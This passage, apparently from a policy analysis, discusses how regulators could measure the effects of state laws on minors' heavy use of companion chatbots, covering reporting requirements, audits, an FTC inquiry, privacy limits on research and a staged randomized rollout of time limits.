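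If companies applied the strictest state's rules everywhere, these comparisons would understate the rules' effects. FPF expects that some may, because following several slightly different laws is difficult. Suppose Washington's rules reduce heavy use among minors by 10 percent, and companies serving 80 percent of minors elsewhere adopt the same rules nationwide. Heavy use elsewhere then falls by 8 percent, and a difference-in-differences study would find an effect of only 2 percent. A federal law that overrode state rules would remove the differences between them.

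### The data regulators would need

No public source shows how many people in each state talk to chatbots for hours a day, and the new laws will do little to change that. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services and their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. Like calls to gambling helplines, these referrals can increase even if the number of people in distress does not, because a company that gets better at detecting distress will report more referrals.

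SB 1119 requires independent audits, with the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots. The audits will cover whether a company follows its own child safety policies and how it tested them, but only a summary will be public. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, so most dedicated companion apps probably won't have to be audited before then.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. An order like this can reveal what a company measured when it chose between versions of a chatbot, which outsiders can't otherwise learn. But answers collected once can't show how use changes after a law takes effect.

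The Dutch gambling regulator offers a better model, because its monthly records from operators showed the effect of the deposit thresholds as soon as the thresholds took effect. For chatbots, the equivalent would be monthly figures, by state and age group, on how many accounts are active for more than one, two or four hours a day and how much revenue those accounts bring in. Regulators would also need the date of each major model change and the results of the company's tests, broken down by how heavily people used the chatbot. Companies could report all of this without anyone reading users' conversations.

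To measure harm as well as use, researchers would have to survey users who agree to link their answers to their account records. Privacy rules could limit this research. New York requires operators to immediately delete the information they use to check a user's age, so researchers could not later use it to compare people just under and just over 18. California limits how operators may use a child's personal information, and its list of permitted purposes does not include research.

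Regulators could avoid many of these problems by introducing a rule in stages. Each operator would apply a new time limit to a random half of eligible accounts and to the rest three months later, much as companies already test their own features. Because the groups would otherwise differ only by chance, any gap in use during those months would be an effect of the limit. The survey would also have to ask about other apps, since a teenager who reaches the limit on one chatbot can open another.
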